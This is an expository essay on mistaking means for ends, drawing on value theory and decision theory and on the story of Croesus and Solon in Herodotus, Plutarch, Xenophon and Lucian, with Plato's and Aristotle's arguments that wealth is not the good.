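# Mistaking Means for Ends: Croesus, Wealth and the Good

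## What is the difference between a means and an end, and how can they be confused?

People mistake a means for an end when they believe, want or act as if something that is good for what it brings about were good in itself. The usual example is wealth, and the person most often used to illustrate the mistake is Croesus, a Lydian king of the sixth century BC who took his treasure as proof that he was the happiest of men. Philosophers since Plato have argued that wealth cannot be what makes a life good, though they disagree about where people who think otherwise go wrong. The mistake is related to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people aim at the measure, but it can occur without a measure.

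Mistaking a means for an end is easier to recognise than to explain. Money is good, most people have sound reasons to want more of it, and even unspent money may be useful as a reserve. The terms "means" and "end" therefore need to be defined carefully.

### A trip to buy chocolate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, begins the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a plan to get chocolate. You put your keys in your pocket because they will get you into the car, which will get you to a shop that has chocolate. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate, so you take the keys out again. They still fit the car and the car still runs, but you no longer have a reason to use either.

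The keys, the car and the drive are instrumental goods, meaning they are good because of what they bring about or make possible. A final good is good for its own sake. The pleasure of eating the chocolate is the nearest thing to a final good in this chain. Yudkowsky uses "terminal value" for what an agent wants for its own sake.

A chain of this sort seems to need an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of someone asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it meets their needs, and if asked why that is good, one might say that perhaps it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something "just is" good, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from that. The earlier links add no value of their own, so a shorter route to the same end loses nothing. If a neighbour turns up with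 a spare bar of chocolate, the drive becomes unnecessary and nobody is worse off, unless they wanted the drive for its own sake.

Something can be good for the sake of another thing without causing it. A clear result on a medical test is welcome as a sign of health, but it doesn't make anyone healthy. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, adds the examples of a cup of sugar that someone values as part of a cake and a canary that a miner values as a sign of safe air. Money is mostly a means in the strict sense of causing other goods, though people also see it as a sign that they have done well.

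### Two distinctions in goodness

Christine Korsgaard (1996) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that the contrast philosophers have often drawn between instrumental and "intrinsic" goods confuses two distinctions. It treats whatever is good for its own sake as if it must be good in itself. The first distinction, between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods, concerns how we value things. In the passage that Pakaluk (2007) reproduces in *Distinguished Distinctions*, the standard examples of things we value as means are tools, money and chores. The second distinction concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsic good has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsic good gets it from another source.

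Something can have extrinsic value and still be valued for its own sake. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen of the same make would be nothing special. The value of Lincoln's pen is extrinsic because it depends on the pen's history, which is a relation to other things. Yet a curator may treasure the pen for its own sake, with no thought of writing with it. In *A Distinction in Value Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) make the general claim that some final values are not intrinsic. Not everyone accepts this. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from W. D. Ross, the value in such cases belongs to the fact that the object played a certain part in people's lives, and the object itself has only a derived value.

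Gold is only metal and a banknote is only paper, so their value comes from outside them. This makes money an extrinsic good. Although it is tempting to infer that nobody can rightly want money for itself, showing that it is not a final good takes a further argument.

Korsgaard's scheme must also be changed before it can describe a miser. She originally used "instrumental" only for a way of valuing things. But Langton (2007) points out in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anyone knew about it. Instrumental goodness must therefore also be a way of having value. With that change, we can compare the value a thing has with the way a person values it and look for mismatches. Money has instrumental value, but the miser values it for its own sake. A schemer makes the opposite mistake when he treats a person, who has value in herself, as a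 mere tool.

For Langton, the miser's error is a bad fit between attitude and object. Korsgaard explains such errors differently. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (1986), she argues that a thing is good if there is a sufficient practical reason to bring it about, and that people sometimes act on insufficient reasons. On that view, we should ask the miser what reason he has for wanting the money, and whether it is sufficient.

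### The decision-theory version

Yudkowsky restates the contrast between means and ends as a small piece of mathematics. A decision-maker has a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a second function gives the probability of each outcome for each action. The expected utility of an action is then a sum over the outcomes:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

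In the example, a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the drug therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, compared with 0.3 for withholding it, so the decision-maker gives the drug.

Penicillin itself has no utility in this calculation. Its value is the gap of 0.6 between the two actions, which comes entirely from the probabilities. If the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two probabilities would swap and the gap would become minus 0.6. The decision-maker's view of what matters would not have changed, since the sister's life would still have a utility of 1.

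In the same example, a second decision-maker would confuse the means with the end by coming to want the injection for its own sake, giving it a utility of 0.7 in addition to the utility of the sister's outcome.

| | Believes penicillin cures | Believes penicillin harms |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only the sister's survival | Gives it (0.9 against 0.3) | Withholds it (0.3 against 0.9) |
| Also wants the injection for itself | Gives it (1.6 against 0.3) | Gives it (1.0 against 0.9) |

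The two behave identically as long as both believe the drug works. Their behavior differs only when that belief changes, because the second keeps injecting his sister even though he expects the drug to harm her. Similarly, as long as wealth buys what a person needs, an observer may be unable to tell whether the person wants the wealth or the things it buys.

Yudkowsky notes that instrumental values disappear in the bare model, where actions lead straight to outcomes. They return once the model includes the steps in between, because a planner who knows that getting into the car usually leads to the shop can aim at getting into the car without working everything out again. An instrumental value is therefore a shortcut, and it has exceptions. Tearing off the car's door with a steam shovel would get someone into the car, but it wouldn't help them get chocolate from the shop. Yudkowsky compares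 confusing the two kinds of value to a type error in programming. Utility and expected utility are both numbers, but that doesn't make them interchangeable, just as wind speed and temperature aren't. English makes the confusion easy because it uses "want" for both an end, as in "I want to save my sister", and a means, as in "I want to give my sister penicillin".

Expected utility theory describes what an agent wants, but it doesn't restrict what may go into the utility function. An agent who assigns utility to coins, and then acts to get as many as possible, is consistent. Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* describes the billionaire Howard Hughes, whose aims in his last years included lying drugged in a dark, sealed room and accumulating vast quantities of land and money. Piper remarks that such ends seem plainly irrational. They may be, but showing this requires a claim about what is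 good or what people have reason to want, which expected utility theory doesn't provide.

### Three ways of getting it wrong

"Treating a means as an end" can refer to a false belief, a desire or a policy, and a person can have any one of these without the other two.

The belief is that the means is good in itself. A person can hold this belief without wanting the means, since judging a thing good does not guarantee wanting it. For example, a man might pick up from his parents the belief that wealth is good in itself and never examine it, yet feel no desire for money and spend all his pay by the end of the month. Tenen gives a parallel case of a student who judges that it would be best to spend the evening in the library, but has no desire to and goes to a party.

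A person can desire a means for its own sake without having any false belief about it. A miser may know that coins are good only for what they buy, yet love having them and count them in the evening. He does not hoard, since he spends money where it is needed, such as on a roofer when his roof leaks, but it hurts him to part with it.

Tenen argues that strong feelings about an object, even painful ones, do not show that a person values it for itself. A driver whose car breaks down just after a repair may slam the bonnet and scowl at the car, even with another one in the garage, and still value cars only for getting about. Tenen looks instead at why a person wants to keep, protect or acquire the thing. If they want to do so because it can contribute to something else, they value it for the sake of that other thing. The miser with the leaking roof, by contrast, wants to keep his coins for no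 further purpose.

People can treat a means as an end by accumulating it without regard to its use. Suppose a woman who grew up poor resolves to save half of everything she earns. Sixty years later she is still doing it, living in a cold house with far more money than she could spend. She takes no pleasure in the money and does not think it good in itself. She sincerely believes she is saving it for later. This is hoarding, which means keeping a resource without ever using it for its purpose. In Yudkowsky's terms, she is relying on a shortcut that worked when she was twenty and that she has never rechecked.

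An observer can't easily tell hoarding from prudence. Money saved in case of illness is useful even if the illness never comes, because its purpose is to provide security. Saving looks more like hoarding when the owner can't imagine any emergency bad enough to justify spending the money.

### Two questions to ask

The simplest way to tell a means from an end is to ask what the thing is for. Aristotle sorts goods this way in a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Korsgaard quotes, where he says that we choose wealth, flutes and instruments in general for the sake of something else. If a saver says her money is for "a house" or "my daughter's schooling", she sees it as a means, but she may also value it for itself. Aristotle holds that we choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness.

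Being unable to say what something is for also proves little. Yudkowsky doubts that people store the whole history of how they came to value things, so they may have a purpose they cannot recall. Tenen allows that a chain of purposes can form a loop, as with a farmer who values himself partly for tending his fields and values tending them partly for the food that keeps him alive. Similarly, a man who saves in order to invest, and invests in order to save, can always give a purpose without reaching a final one. Philosophers have also doubted that there must be a fixed final end. John Dewey held that what is an end in one setting is a means in another, and Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic.

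A sharper test is to ask whether you would want the thing if it could bring about nothing further. Aristotle uses this test too, saying that we would choose honour, pleasure and virtue even "if nothing resulted from them". Most people would lose interest in a chest of coins that no one would ever accept, exchange or admire, which is good evidence that they wanted money as a means. The evidence is not conclusive, because a person may value a thing for itself but only if it is useful, as a carpenter may value a fine plane.

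If a person would still want a thing that had no effects, her interest goes beyond its effects, but she does not necessarily want it for its own sake. Langton describes a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of its connection with his marriage. He might well want the ring even if it had no effects, yet he values it for the sake of something else. G. E. Moore's isolation test is stricter. It asks whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely alone, which removes the thing's connections as well as its effects. Lincoln's pen could pass the first test but would presumably fail Moore's.

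Hypothetical questions are also easy to answer badly. Yudkowsky thinks they can often reveal where a value came from, but warns that misleading dilemmas are common. Someone who tries to picture worthless coins may still feel the attraction of real ones. Even an honest, accurate "yes" shows only that a person wants something, not whether it is worth wanting in that way, which is what Plato and Aristotle were arguing about.

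The miser who loves his coins would want them even if nobody accepted them, which shows that he treats money as an end. The woman in the cold house says that money is for spending and that she would have no use for coins nobody accepts. She is right on both points, and we could find a mistake only by looking at what she has done with her money for sixty years.

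## What did Croesus believe, and what did Solon say against it?

Croesus was king of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, until the Persians under Cyrus conquered it in the 540s BC. He left no account of what he thought about wealth. The story of his meeting with Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, comes from Herodotus, a Greek historian who wrote more than a century later (*Histories* I 29-32). Other Greek writers retold the story, and some gave Croesus different beliefs.

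### The meeting at Sardis

Solon had given Athens new laws, and the Athenians had sworn to live under them for ten years. Only he could authorise their repeal, so he left the city to avoid being forced to do so. He went to Egypt and then to Sardis, the Lydian capital, which was at the height of its wealth. Croesus lodged him in the palace. On the third or fourth day he had servants show Solon round the treasuries, and afterwards he asked who was the happiest man Solon had ever seen. Herodotus says Croesus asked because he thought he himself was the happiest.

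The tour may have been partly a bribe. Branscome (2015), in *Waiting for Solon*, argues that Croesus meant to overawe Solon and to hint at what he might earn with a pleasing answer. Elsewhere, Herodotus tells how Croesus let another Athenian, Alcmaeon, keep as much gold as he could carry out on his body. Alcmaeon put on an oversized tunic and boots, stuffed them with gold dust, and put more in his hair and mouth. Croesus laughed and gave him the same amount again.

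Instead of flattering Croesus, Solon named Tellus, an Athenian Croesus had evidently never heard of. Tellus lived while his city was flourishing, had fine sons, and saw all his grandchildren grow up. He was comfortably off by Athenian standards. He died in a battle near Eleusis after helping to rout the enemy, and the Athenians gave him a public funeral where he fell.

Croesus hoped for second place at least. Solon gave it to Cleobis and Biton, two brothers from Argos who had enough to live on and had won prizes as athletes. Their mother had to get to a festival of the goddess Hera by ox-cart, but the oxen did not come back from the field in time, so the brothers yoked themselves to the cart and pulled her about five miles to the festival. She prayed to Hera to give them the best thing a human being can have. They feasted, fell asleep in the temple and never woke up.

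Croesus angrily asked whether his happiness counted for so little that Solon ranked him below private men. Solon replied that a long life of seventy years has 26,250 days, including the extra months that keep the calendar in step with the seasons, and that each day brings something different. He could see that Croesus was very rich and ruled many peoples, but he could not call him happy until he heard that Croesus had ended his life well.

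Solon then compared a rich man who is unlucky with a lucky man of moderate means. The rich man's two advantages are that he can satisfy his desires more easily and bear a disaster better. The lucky man is less able to bear disasters, but his luck keeps them away. He also has a sound body, good health, good children and good looks. If he dies well too, he is the happy man Croesus was asking about. Until then, Solon said, he should be called fortunate rather than happy. Just as no country produces everything it needs, no person has every good thing. The happiest person is whoever has the most of them, keeps them to the end and dies peacefully.

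Croesus sent Solon away. As Arieti explains in *Croesus and Solon*, Croesus thought him a fool for disregarding present prosperity and looking to how every matter ends.

### The pyre

Herodotus supposes that what happened next was divine vengeance on Croesus for thinking himself the happiest of men. First a hunting accident killed his son Atys. Then Croesus went to war with Persia, encouraged by an oracle's prediction that he would bring down a great empire, which turned out to be his own. In Herodotus's account of the siege of Sardis, a soldier called Hyroiades found a way up a cliff that the Lydians had left unguarded because they thought nobody could climb it.

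Cyrus put Croesus in chains on top of a great pyre, with fourteen young Lydians beside him. Croesus remembered Solon's saying that no one living is happy, groaned, and called out Solon's name three times. Cyrus sent interpreters to ask whom he was calling, and after a long silence Croesus answered that he would have given great wealth for every ruler to talk with this man. When they pressed him, he told them that Solon had seen his riches and made light of them, and that everything had turned out as Solon said.

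By then the edges of the pyre were burning. Cyrus reflected that he was a man too, that he was burning someone who had once been as fortunate as he was, and that nothing human is secure. He ordered his men to put out the fire, but they could not. Croesus prayed to Apollo, reminding the god of the gifts he had offered, and a storm broke out of a clear sky and put out the flames.

Later Croesus watched the Persian soldiers looting Sardis and asked Cyrus what they were doing. Cyrus said they were plundering Croesus's city and carrying off his wealth. Croesus answered that he no longer owned any of it and the soldiers were robbing Cyrus. He warned that whichever soldier got the most would rebel, and advised Cyrus to post guards at the gates and take back a tenth of the loot as an offering to Zeus.

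It is less clear what Croesus had learned. Arieti's *Croesus on the Pyre* argues that he learned that happiness consists of a prospering state, good children and a glorious death, not money, but Herodotus never has him say so. When Croesus repeats Solon's lesson to Cyrus, he leaves out Tellus and the two brothers, and Cyrus is impressed by the idea that fortune changes. Croesus's advice about the loot assumes that great wealth makes a man dangerous. He now values conversation with Solon above great wealth, which is a real change but not a new theory of happiness.

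### Did the two men meet?

Solon and Croesus probably never met. Solon was archon, or chief magistrate, in 594/3 BC, and the usual dates for Croesus's reign are 560 to 546. If Solon made his laws as archon and travelled for the next ten years, he was home more than twenty years before Croesus became king. Branscome thinks Herodotus may have invented the encounter, though he allows that Solon could have visited later, in old age.

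The dates are open to doubt. Wallace (2016), in *Redating Croesus*, points out that Herodotus liked traditional numbers, and that a reign of fourteen years may be seven good years followed by seven bad ones. He argues that Croesus was already ruling in the 580s. Fischer-Bossert, in *Early Lydian Coinage and Chronology*, also wants to revise the dates, because the order of the early coins does not match Herodotus's list of kings. An earlier reign would remove the main obstacle to a meeting, but it would not be evidence that one took place.

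The story of Croesus's rescue from the pyre is also doubtful. Brouwers, in *The happiness of King Croesus*, thinks that Croesus most likely died when his kingdom fell, and Wallace suspects that Herodotus invented Croesus's later career as an adviser to Persian kings. Plutarch, in *Plutarch's Lives, Vol. I*, knew that some people rejected the meeting between Solon and Croesus because the dates did not fit, but he told the story anyway because it suited Solon's character. The beliefs discussed here are therefore those of Croesus as a character in Greek literature.

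The wealth was real, however. Herodotus says the Lydians were the first people he knew of to mint gold and silver coins. Kroll (2010), in *The Coins of Sardis*, traces coinage back to electrum, a natural mixture of gold and silver that people panned from Lydian streams. The proportions varied, so a bag of small nuggets was almost impossible to value. In the seventh century BC, authorities in the region began to issue lumps of fixed weight with a stamp that guaranteed their value, so people could count their money instead of testing it.

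The Lydian kings took advantage of this trust. Natural electrum was about 73 per cent gold, but their coins were only 54 per cent gold, and Kroll estimates the profit at 15 to 20 per cent. Croesus called in the electrum and replaced it with coins of pure gold and pure silver. Excavators at Sardis found a small silver coin just in front of the skull of a young man who had probably died in the Persian attack. Herodotus doesn't connect any of this with the conversation. Solon toured the king's treasure in general, and neither man mentions coins.

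### Two objections

Solon makes two points against Croesus. The first is that wealth is only one part of a happy life, and a man can be very rich yet lack health or children. The second is that nobody can judge a life before its end, because any of the goods in it may be lost.

Someone can accept either point and reject the other. A man who thinks happiness consists only of wealth can agree with Solon about waiting for the end, and conclude that the happiest man is the one who dies richest. On his view, losing his fortune would make him unhappy, but it would give him no reason to change that view. The fall of Sardis therefore shows that wealth can be lost, but it doesn't refute the idea that wealth is what matters. Sons and cities can be lost too, so Tellus's happiness was also at risk until the day he died.

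Only the point about components bears on whether Croesus overrated wealth. Solon makes it by comparing the rich man with the lucky one, which takes up about a third of his speech. Most of the rest is about chance and endings. Croesus dismisses Solon for telling him to look to the end, and on the pyre he remembers Solon's claim that no living person is happy.

Solon accepts that wealth has some value. He grants the rich man two real advantages, and all the people he admires are well off. Hollmann (2015), in *Solon in Herodotus*, notes that Cleobis and Biton had more than a bare living, since their mother was a priestess at an important shrine and they were prize-winning athletes. In a poem attributed to Solon, the speaker says he wants money but does not want to get it unjustly.

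The point about time can mean two things, as M. Lloyd observes in an article that Arieti cites. The story of Tellus fits the cautious claim that we can safely call people happy only once they are dead, while the story of the brothers fits the stranger claim that people are happy only when they are dead. Solon says that the god used the brothers to show that death is better than life.

### Aristotle's answer

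In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle finds difficulties in both versions. He thinks it absurd to say that a man is happy when he is dead, especially since he believes happiness is an activity. The cautious claim assumes that misfortune cannot affect the dead, but people commonly think that a dead man can be honoured or disgraced, and that what happens to his children matters to him in some way. If they are right, it is not safe to call a man happy even after his death.

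He also finds a paradox in waiting until someone has died to call them happy. If a woman is happy from the age of forty until she dies at seventy, Solon will let us say after her death that she was happy at sixty. But if that is true, someone who called her happy when she was sixty was right, and there was no need to wait.

People want to wait until a man's life is over before calling him happy, because fortune changes and they think of happiness as lasting. Aristotle denies that happiness simply follows fortune. If it did, he agrees, we would have to call the same man happy one year and wretched the next. A human life also needs some good fortune, but virtuous activity is what makes it happy, and that is more lasting than anything else people do. A happy man makes the best of his circumstances, as a good shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the leather he has. He will never become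 miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or mean.

Aristotle then concedes that a man will not be blessed if he meets with fortunes like those of Priam, the king of Troy who lost his sons and his city in old age. Great misfortunes "crush and maim" happiness, and recovery from them takes a long time. Aristotle's happy man also needs enough external goods throughout a complete life. Aristotle would call living people happy if they meet these conditions and will go on meeting them. Nobody can know in advance that they will, so his view keeps some of Solon's caution.

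Segev (2013), in *Uncovering the True "Wealth" of Happiness*, reads Solon as adding up fortunate moments and credits Aristotle with making happiness a matter of character. This is a little unfair to Solon, who counts 26,250 days as occasions when something could go wrong and never treats them as units of happiness. But Segev is right that Solon and Aristotle disagree about how far happiness depends on luck. They are closer on wealth, which Aristotle considers at most part of what a happy life needs.

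### What Croesus was asking

Croesus asks who is the most *olbios* of men, a word that can mean either "rich" or, more broadly, "happy" or "blessed". Hollmann argues that Croesus and Solon use it in different senses. Herodotus has just used the word for the contents of the treasuries, so when Croesus asks his question straight after the tour, he is thinking of riches and good fortune. Solon means a lasting blessedness that a man can have only after death.

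The stories end with the Athenians giving Tellus great honours at his grave and the Argives sending statues of the two brothers to the sanctuary at Delphi. Hollmann takes these as signs of hero cult, the Greek practice of worshipping certain dead men as powerful beings. On his reading, Solon is speaking in a kind of code that Croesus is not yet ready to understand.

Herodotus does not say outright that anyone worshipped Tellus or the brothers, and there is a plainer reading. Segev quotes the commentator David Asheri, who thinks the noun *olbos* means good fortune that has proved permanent, as opposed to luck that may pass. Both kinds of fortune consist of the same ordinary things, such as health, children, strength and a good income. Solon's poems don't settle the matter. In one, the speaker calls a man *olbios* for having boys, horses, hunting dogs and a friend abroad, which is close to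 how Croesus uses the word. In another, the speaker asks the Muses for *olbos*, and Hollmann doubts that anyone would pray to the goddesses of poetry for money.

If Croesus only meant to ask who was richest, he may well have been right to expect his own name. He and Solon would simply have misunderstood each other, and Croesus would have made no mistake about happiness. But when he gets angry, Croesus changes the word and complains that Solon has dismissed his *eudaimonia*, the usual word in Greek philosophy for a happy or flourishing life, judged as a whole. Arieti suggests that Croesus's idea of prosperity had widened during the conversation, though he still put himself first. Or he may have meant happiness from the beginning and thought that the treasuries proved his case. Either way, by the time he protests, he is claiming more than wealth.

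### Gold, friends and iron

Plutarch, writing some five centuries after Herodotus, makes Croesus's opinion much plainer. His Croesus receives Solon covered in jewels, dyed cloth and gold. When Solon shows no astonishment, Croesus has the treasure chambers opened. After hearing about Tellus, Croesus decides that Solon is strange and uncouth because he "did not make an abundance of gold and silver his measure of happiness". This implies that Croesus did, though Plutarch leaves open whether he took gold for a sign of happiness or a means to it. As Hollmann notes, the word *olbios* does not appear in Plutarch's version, so its ambiguity is gone.

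Xenophon also asks what Croesus's gold was for in the *Cyropaedia*, a largely fictional life of Cyrus from the fourth century BC. After his defeat, Croesus warns Cyrus that giving so much away will make him poor, when he could be storing up more gold than any other man. Cyrus asks how much he would have by now if he had followed this advice, and Croesus names a large sum. Cyrus then sends Hystaspas round his friends with a letter saying that he needs money, and asks each of them to write down how much he could provide. Croesus adds up the pledges, which come to many times his figure.

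This demonstration proves less than Cyrus suggests. A king's friends may not feel free to refuse him. Even if their pledges were sincere, they show only that generosity can be a better way to have money available than hoarding. A man who cared only about money could draw the same lesson and give presents as an investment.

Cyrus then makes a better argument. He admits he wants wealth as insatiably as anyone. But other people, he says, bury what they don't need or wear themselves out counting and guarding it, although they can't eat more than they can hold or wear more than they can carry. If guarding the most wealth made people happy, the happiest men would be the sentries on the city walls, who guard everything in the city. He thinks the happiest man is the one who can honestly acquire the most and use the most for noble ends. The sentries are a good counterexample to the idea that keeping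 wealth is enough to make people happy, although Croesus could reply that they don't own what they guard. Cyrus would then have to rely on his remarks about food and clothes, which apply to owners too.

In *Charon*, a dialogue from the second century AD, the satirist Lucian adds a scene to Croesus's meeting with Solon. Charon, the ferryman of the dead, is visiting the world of the living with the god Hermes. He sees gold for the first time and finds nothing special about it except its weight. Charon and Hermes listen as Croesus, who is sending gold ingots to Apollo at Delphi, tells Solon that the god needs them. Solon asks whether Lydia produces iron, and Croesus says it has little.

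Solon then gets Croesus to agree that someone who saves a life is better than the person he saves. He asks whether the Lydians would need gold or iron swords if Cyrus attacked, and Croesus says iron. Solon replies that without iron the Lydians would lose their gold to Persia, so iron must be better than gold.

The argument is quick and not very strong. A country with little iron of its own could use gold to buy some. Even if iron is better in a war, that does not make it good in itself. Solon seems to see this, because when Croesus asks whether he should send iron to Delphi instead, Solon says that Apollo has no use for iron either. Both metals are useful only to someone who needs what they can do.

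### Did Croesus think wealth was the good?

In Greek ethics, "the good" is the final good, for whose sake we choose everything else. Croesus never says in these texts that wealth is the good. In Herodotus, he believes he is the happiest of men, and Herodotus suggests why by putting the tour of the treasuries first. We can reasonably infer that Croesus thought his treasure showed how happy he was. But he was also proud of being a king. He objected to ranking below private men, and Solon's answer mentioned the peoples he ruled as well as his riches.

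Herodotus also shows Croesus caring about things other than gold. He did everything he could for a son who could not speak, and even sent messengers to Delphi about him. He also gave gold to Alcmaeon in return for help and to Apollo in the hope of favour, so in those dealings at least he treated it as a means.

Arieti describes Croesus's mistake as confusing a part with the whole. This fits Herodotus better than saying that Croesus mistook a means for an end. A father who thought happiness was only a matter of having good children would also be taking a part for the whole, but he would not be mistaking a means for an end, since children are not merely useful. Solon doesn't say whether wealth is a part of happiness in its own right or only helps to provide the other parts. Both advantages he allows the rich man are things that money does for its owner, which suggests that wealth is a means,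 but he weighs them against health and good looks as if they were all goods of one kind.

Plutarch's account comes closest to the belief that people now associate with Croesus, and Xenophon's comes closest to the behaviour. Yet even Xenophon's Croesus gives a reason when he tells Cyrus to pile up gold, which is that he is afraid Cyrus will end up poor.

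## How did Plato and Aristotle argue that wealth is not the good?

Solon left open whether wealth is part of happiness or only a means to it. Plato and Aristotle took up the question in the fourth century BC, and both treated wealth as a means. Some of their arguments show only that wealth is not the good, the end for which we choose everything else. Health is not the good either, yet a person can reasonably want it for its own sake. An argument that wealth is not the good may therefore not show that a miser is wrong to want money for its own sake.

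### Wine for a poisoned son

Plato's *Lysis* is a conversation about friendship between Socrates, Plato's teacher, and two boys. The Greek word for "friend" can also describe anything a person holds dear, so Socrates can ask why medicine is a friend to a sick man. He argues as follows:

1. A sick man holds medicine dear for the sake of health, and he holds health dear as well.
2. If he holds health dear for the sake of something else, he must hold that other thing dear too, and we can ask the same question about it.
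3. We would wear ourselves out going on like this, unless we reached some first thing that people hold dear for the sake of nothing else.
4. Only this first thing is truly dear. The others are like phantoms of it, and they may deceive us.

Socrates imagines a father who prizes his son above all his possessions and learns that the boy has drunk hemlock. If the father believes that wine will save the boy, he will value the wine and the cup that holds it. But he does not value three pints of wine or a clay cup as much as his son. In the same way, Socrates says, we often talk of setting great value on gold and silver, when we really value whatever we want them for.

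The argument has several gaps. A chain of purposes might loop and never reach a first thing. Socrates also treats health the same way as gold. If only the first thing is truly dear, nobody can love health both for itself and for what it lets him do, and the argument has no special force against wealth. Socrates also assumes that gold is not the first thing. A miser would disagree, but neither of the boys is a miser. Socrates never says what the first thing is, and the conversation ends without a definition of friendship.

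### Where Glaucon puts money

In Plato's *Republic* (1930, in Paul Shorey's translation), his brother Glaucon asks Socrates to agree that there are three kinds of goods. We welcome some purely for their own sake, such as joy and harmless pleasures. We love others both for themselves and for their consequences, such as understanding, sight and health. Goods of the third kind are "laborious and painful yet beneficial", and we would accept them only for their rewards. Glaucon's examples are exercise, medical treatment, the practice of medicine and making money in general.

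Vlastos, in *Happiness and Virtue in Socrates' Moral Theory*, infers that money-making cannot be part of happiness on this scheme, because every part of happiness must be something we want for itself, and we want to make money only for what comes of it.

But Glaucon is sorting goods here to find out where justice belongs, and he gives no argument about money. He says most people class justice with the burdensome things. Socrates thinks we should love it both for itself and for its results, and he spends much of the *Republic* defending that answer, but he accepts what Glaucon says about money without discussion.

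Glaucon also lists making money, which is different from having it. Exercise is a burden, but it produces health, which Glaucon says we love for itself. Similarly, a man might hate his work and love the fortune it brings him.

To test whether a man is just for justice's sake or for the gifts and honours, Glaucon imagines a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be wicked, and who suffers for it until he dies. We can test wealth the same way by imagining a man whose great fortune does nothing for him, like the chest of coins that nobody would accept or admire. Glaucon expects people to disagree about whether the just man is still better off than a successful villain, but far fewer people would see anything to envy in the rich man.

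### Having, using and using well

Plato does argue about having wealth in the *Euthydemus*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924). Socrates and a young man called Cleinias have agreed that people are happy if they have many goods, such as wealth, health and beauty. Socrates then leads him to a different view:

1. Goods make us happy only if they benefit us.
2. They benefit us only if we use them. Food does nothing for a man who doesn't eat it, and a carpenter with all his tools and plenty of wood gains nothing if he does no carpentry. A man who has wealth and never uses it is therefore not happy because of it.
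3. We must also use goods rightly. Using a thing wrongly does harm, while leaving it alone does neither good nor harm.
4. Knowledge is what makes our use right. Carpenters need to know carpentry in order to use wood, and people need knowledge in the same way to use wealth, health and beauty.
5. Someone who lacks sense is better off with less. A poor man can do less than a rich one, so he makes fewer mistakes, does less harm and is less miserable.
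6. Wealth and the rest therefore have no worth in themselves. If ignorance guides them they are greater evils than their opposites, and if wisdom guides them they are greater goods.

Socrates concludes that wisdom is good, ignorance is bad, and nothing else is either.

The claim that goods benefit us only in use is a good argument against hoarding. The woman who saves half her income for sixty years and lives in a cold house is like the carpenter who never builds anything. Prudent savers can reply that they use a reserve by relying on it, which seems fair. But the miser can also say that he uses his coins by counting them. Socrates' examples are all provisions and tools, which everyone agrees are for something. Cheerfulness, though, seems good without being used for anything. The claim applies to wealth only if wealth is like food or timber, which the miser denies.

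The argument about misuse doesn't have this weakness. A reckless gambler can lose only what he owns or can borrow, so a large inheritance lets him harm himself more. If the same sum improves one life and ruins another, having it can't be what makes a life good.

Wealth could still be worth wanting for itself. Socrates says that a foolish man does less if he is a coward than if he is brave, so courage can make things worse too. Aristotle says that wealth has ruined some men and courage has killed others, but he still thinks we would choose the virtues for their own sake.

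### Is wealth a good at all?

Socrates says that wealth is a greater good than poverty when wisdom guides it. Moments later he says that only wisdom is good. Scholars disagree about which statement to accept without qualification.

*Socrates the stoic* argues that Socrates is speaking literally when he calls wisdom the only good. On this reading, wealth is not a good even when a wise person has it. The Stoics later held a similar view.

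The alternative is that wealth is good on condition that wisdom directs it. Just before his conclusion, Socrates says that wealth and poverty have no worth "in themselves", and he may expect Cleinias to apply those words to the conclusion too. Vlastos finds the same thought in the *Apology*, Plato's version of Socrates' speech at his trial. In Vlastos's translation, Socrates tells the jury that virtue does not come from wealth, but that virtue makes wealth and everything else good for people.

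Vlastos also explains why the stricter view is hard to believe. He imagines having to choose between two beds, one with clean sheets and one in which a drunk has been sick. Sleeping in the filthy bed would not make him less virtuous, so if virtue were the whole of happiness, it would not make him less happy either. On that view, the biblical Job would be as happy after losing his health, family and camels as he was before.

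Vlastos thinks that Socrates held a milder view, on which virtue is enough for happiness but other goods add a little to it when used virtuously. Job, for example, would gain more from recovering his health than from getting back his camels. Wealth would then be a very small part of happiness, which is still more than Glaucon allows. Vlastos separates Socrates' view from the one Plato gives in most of the *Republic*.

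The example of the beds shows that the stricter view is implausible, but Socrates may have held it anyway. In the *Euthydemus* the conditional reading seems slightly better, because it lets him mean both things he says. If wisdom is the only good, Croesus was wrong to count his gold as a good at all, but if wealth is good when wisdom directs it, his gold could have been good for him and he lacked the wisdom to make it so.

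Even if wisdom is the only thing good in itself, it may not be enough for happiness. *Wisdom and Happiness in Euthydemus 278–282*, by Russell Jones, opposes the common view that Socrates claims in this passage that wisdom is enough. Jones thinks this claim would be hard to square with Socrates' argument. The carpenter, for example, can't make a table without wood, even if he knows everything about carpentry. Socrates does say that a wise man doesn't need good fortune, but he doesn't say what such a man would do if he had nothing to use.

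### Aristotle's two marks of the good

Aristotle observes that most people call the good "happiness" but disagree about what it is. Even the same man may think it is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. In chapter 5 of the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers lives devoted to pleasure, honour and contemplation, and gives the money-making life only a few lines. Wealth is evidently not the good, he says, because it is "merely useful as a means to something else". Pleasure and virtue have better claims, since we choose them on their own account, but he doesn't think they are the good either.

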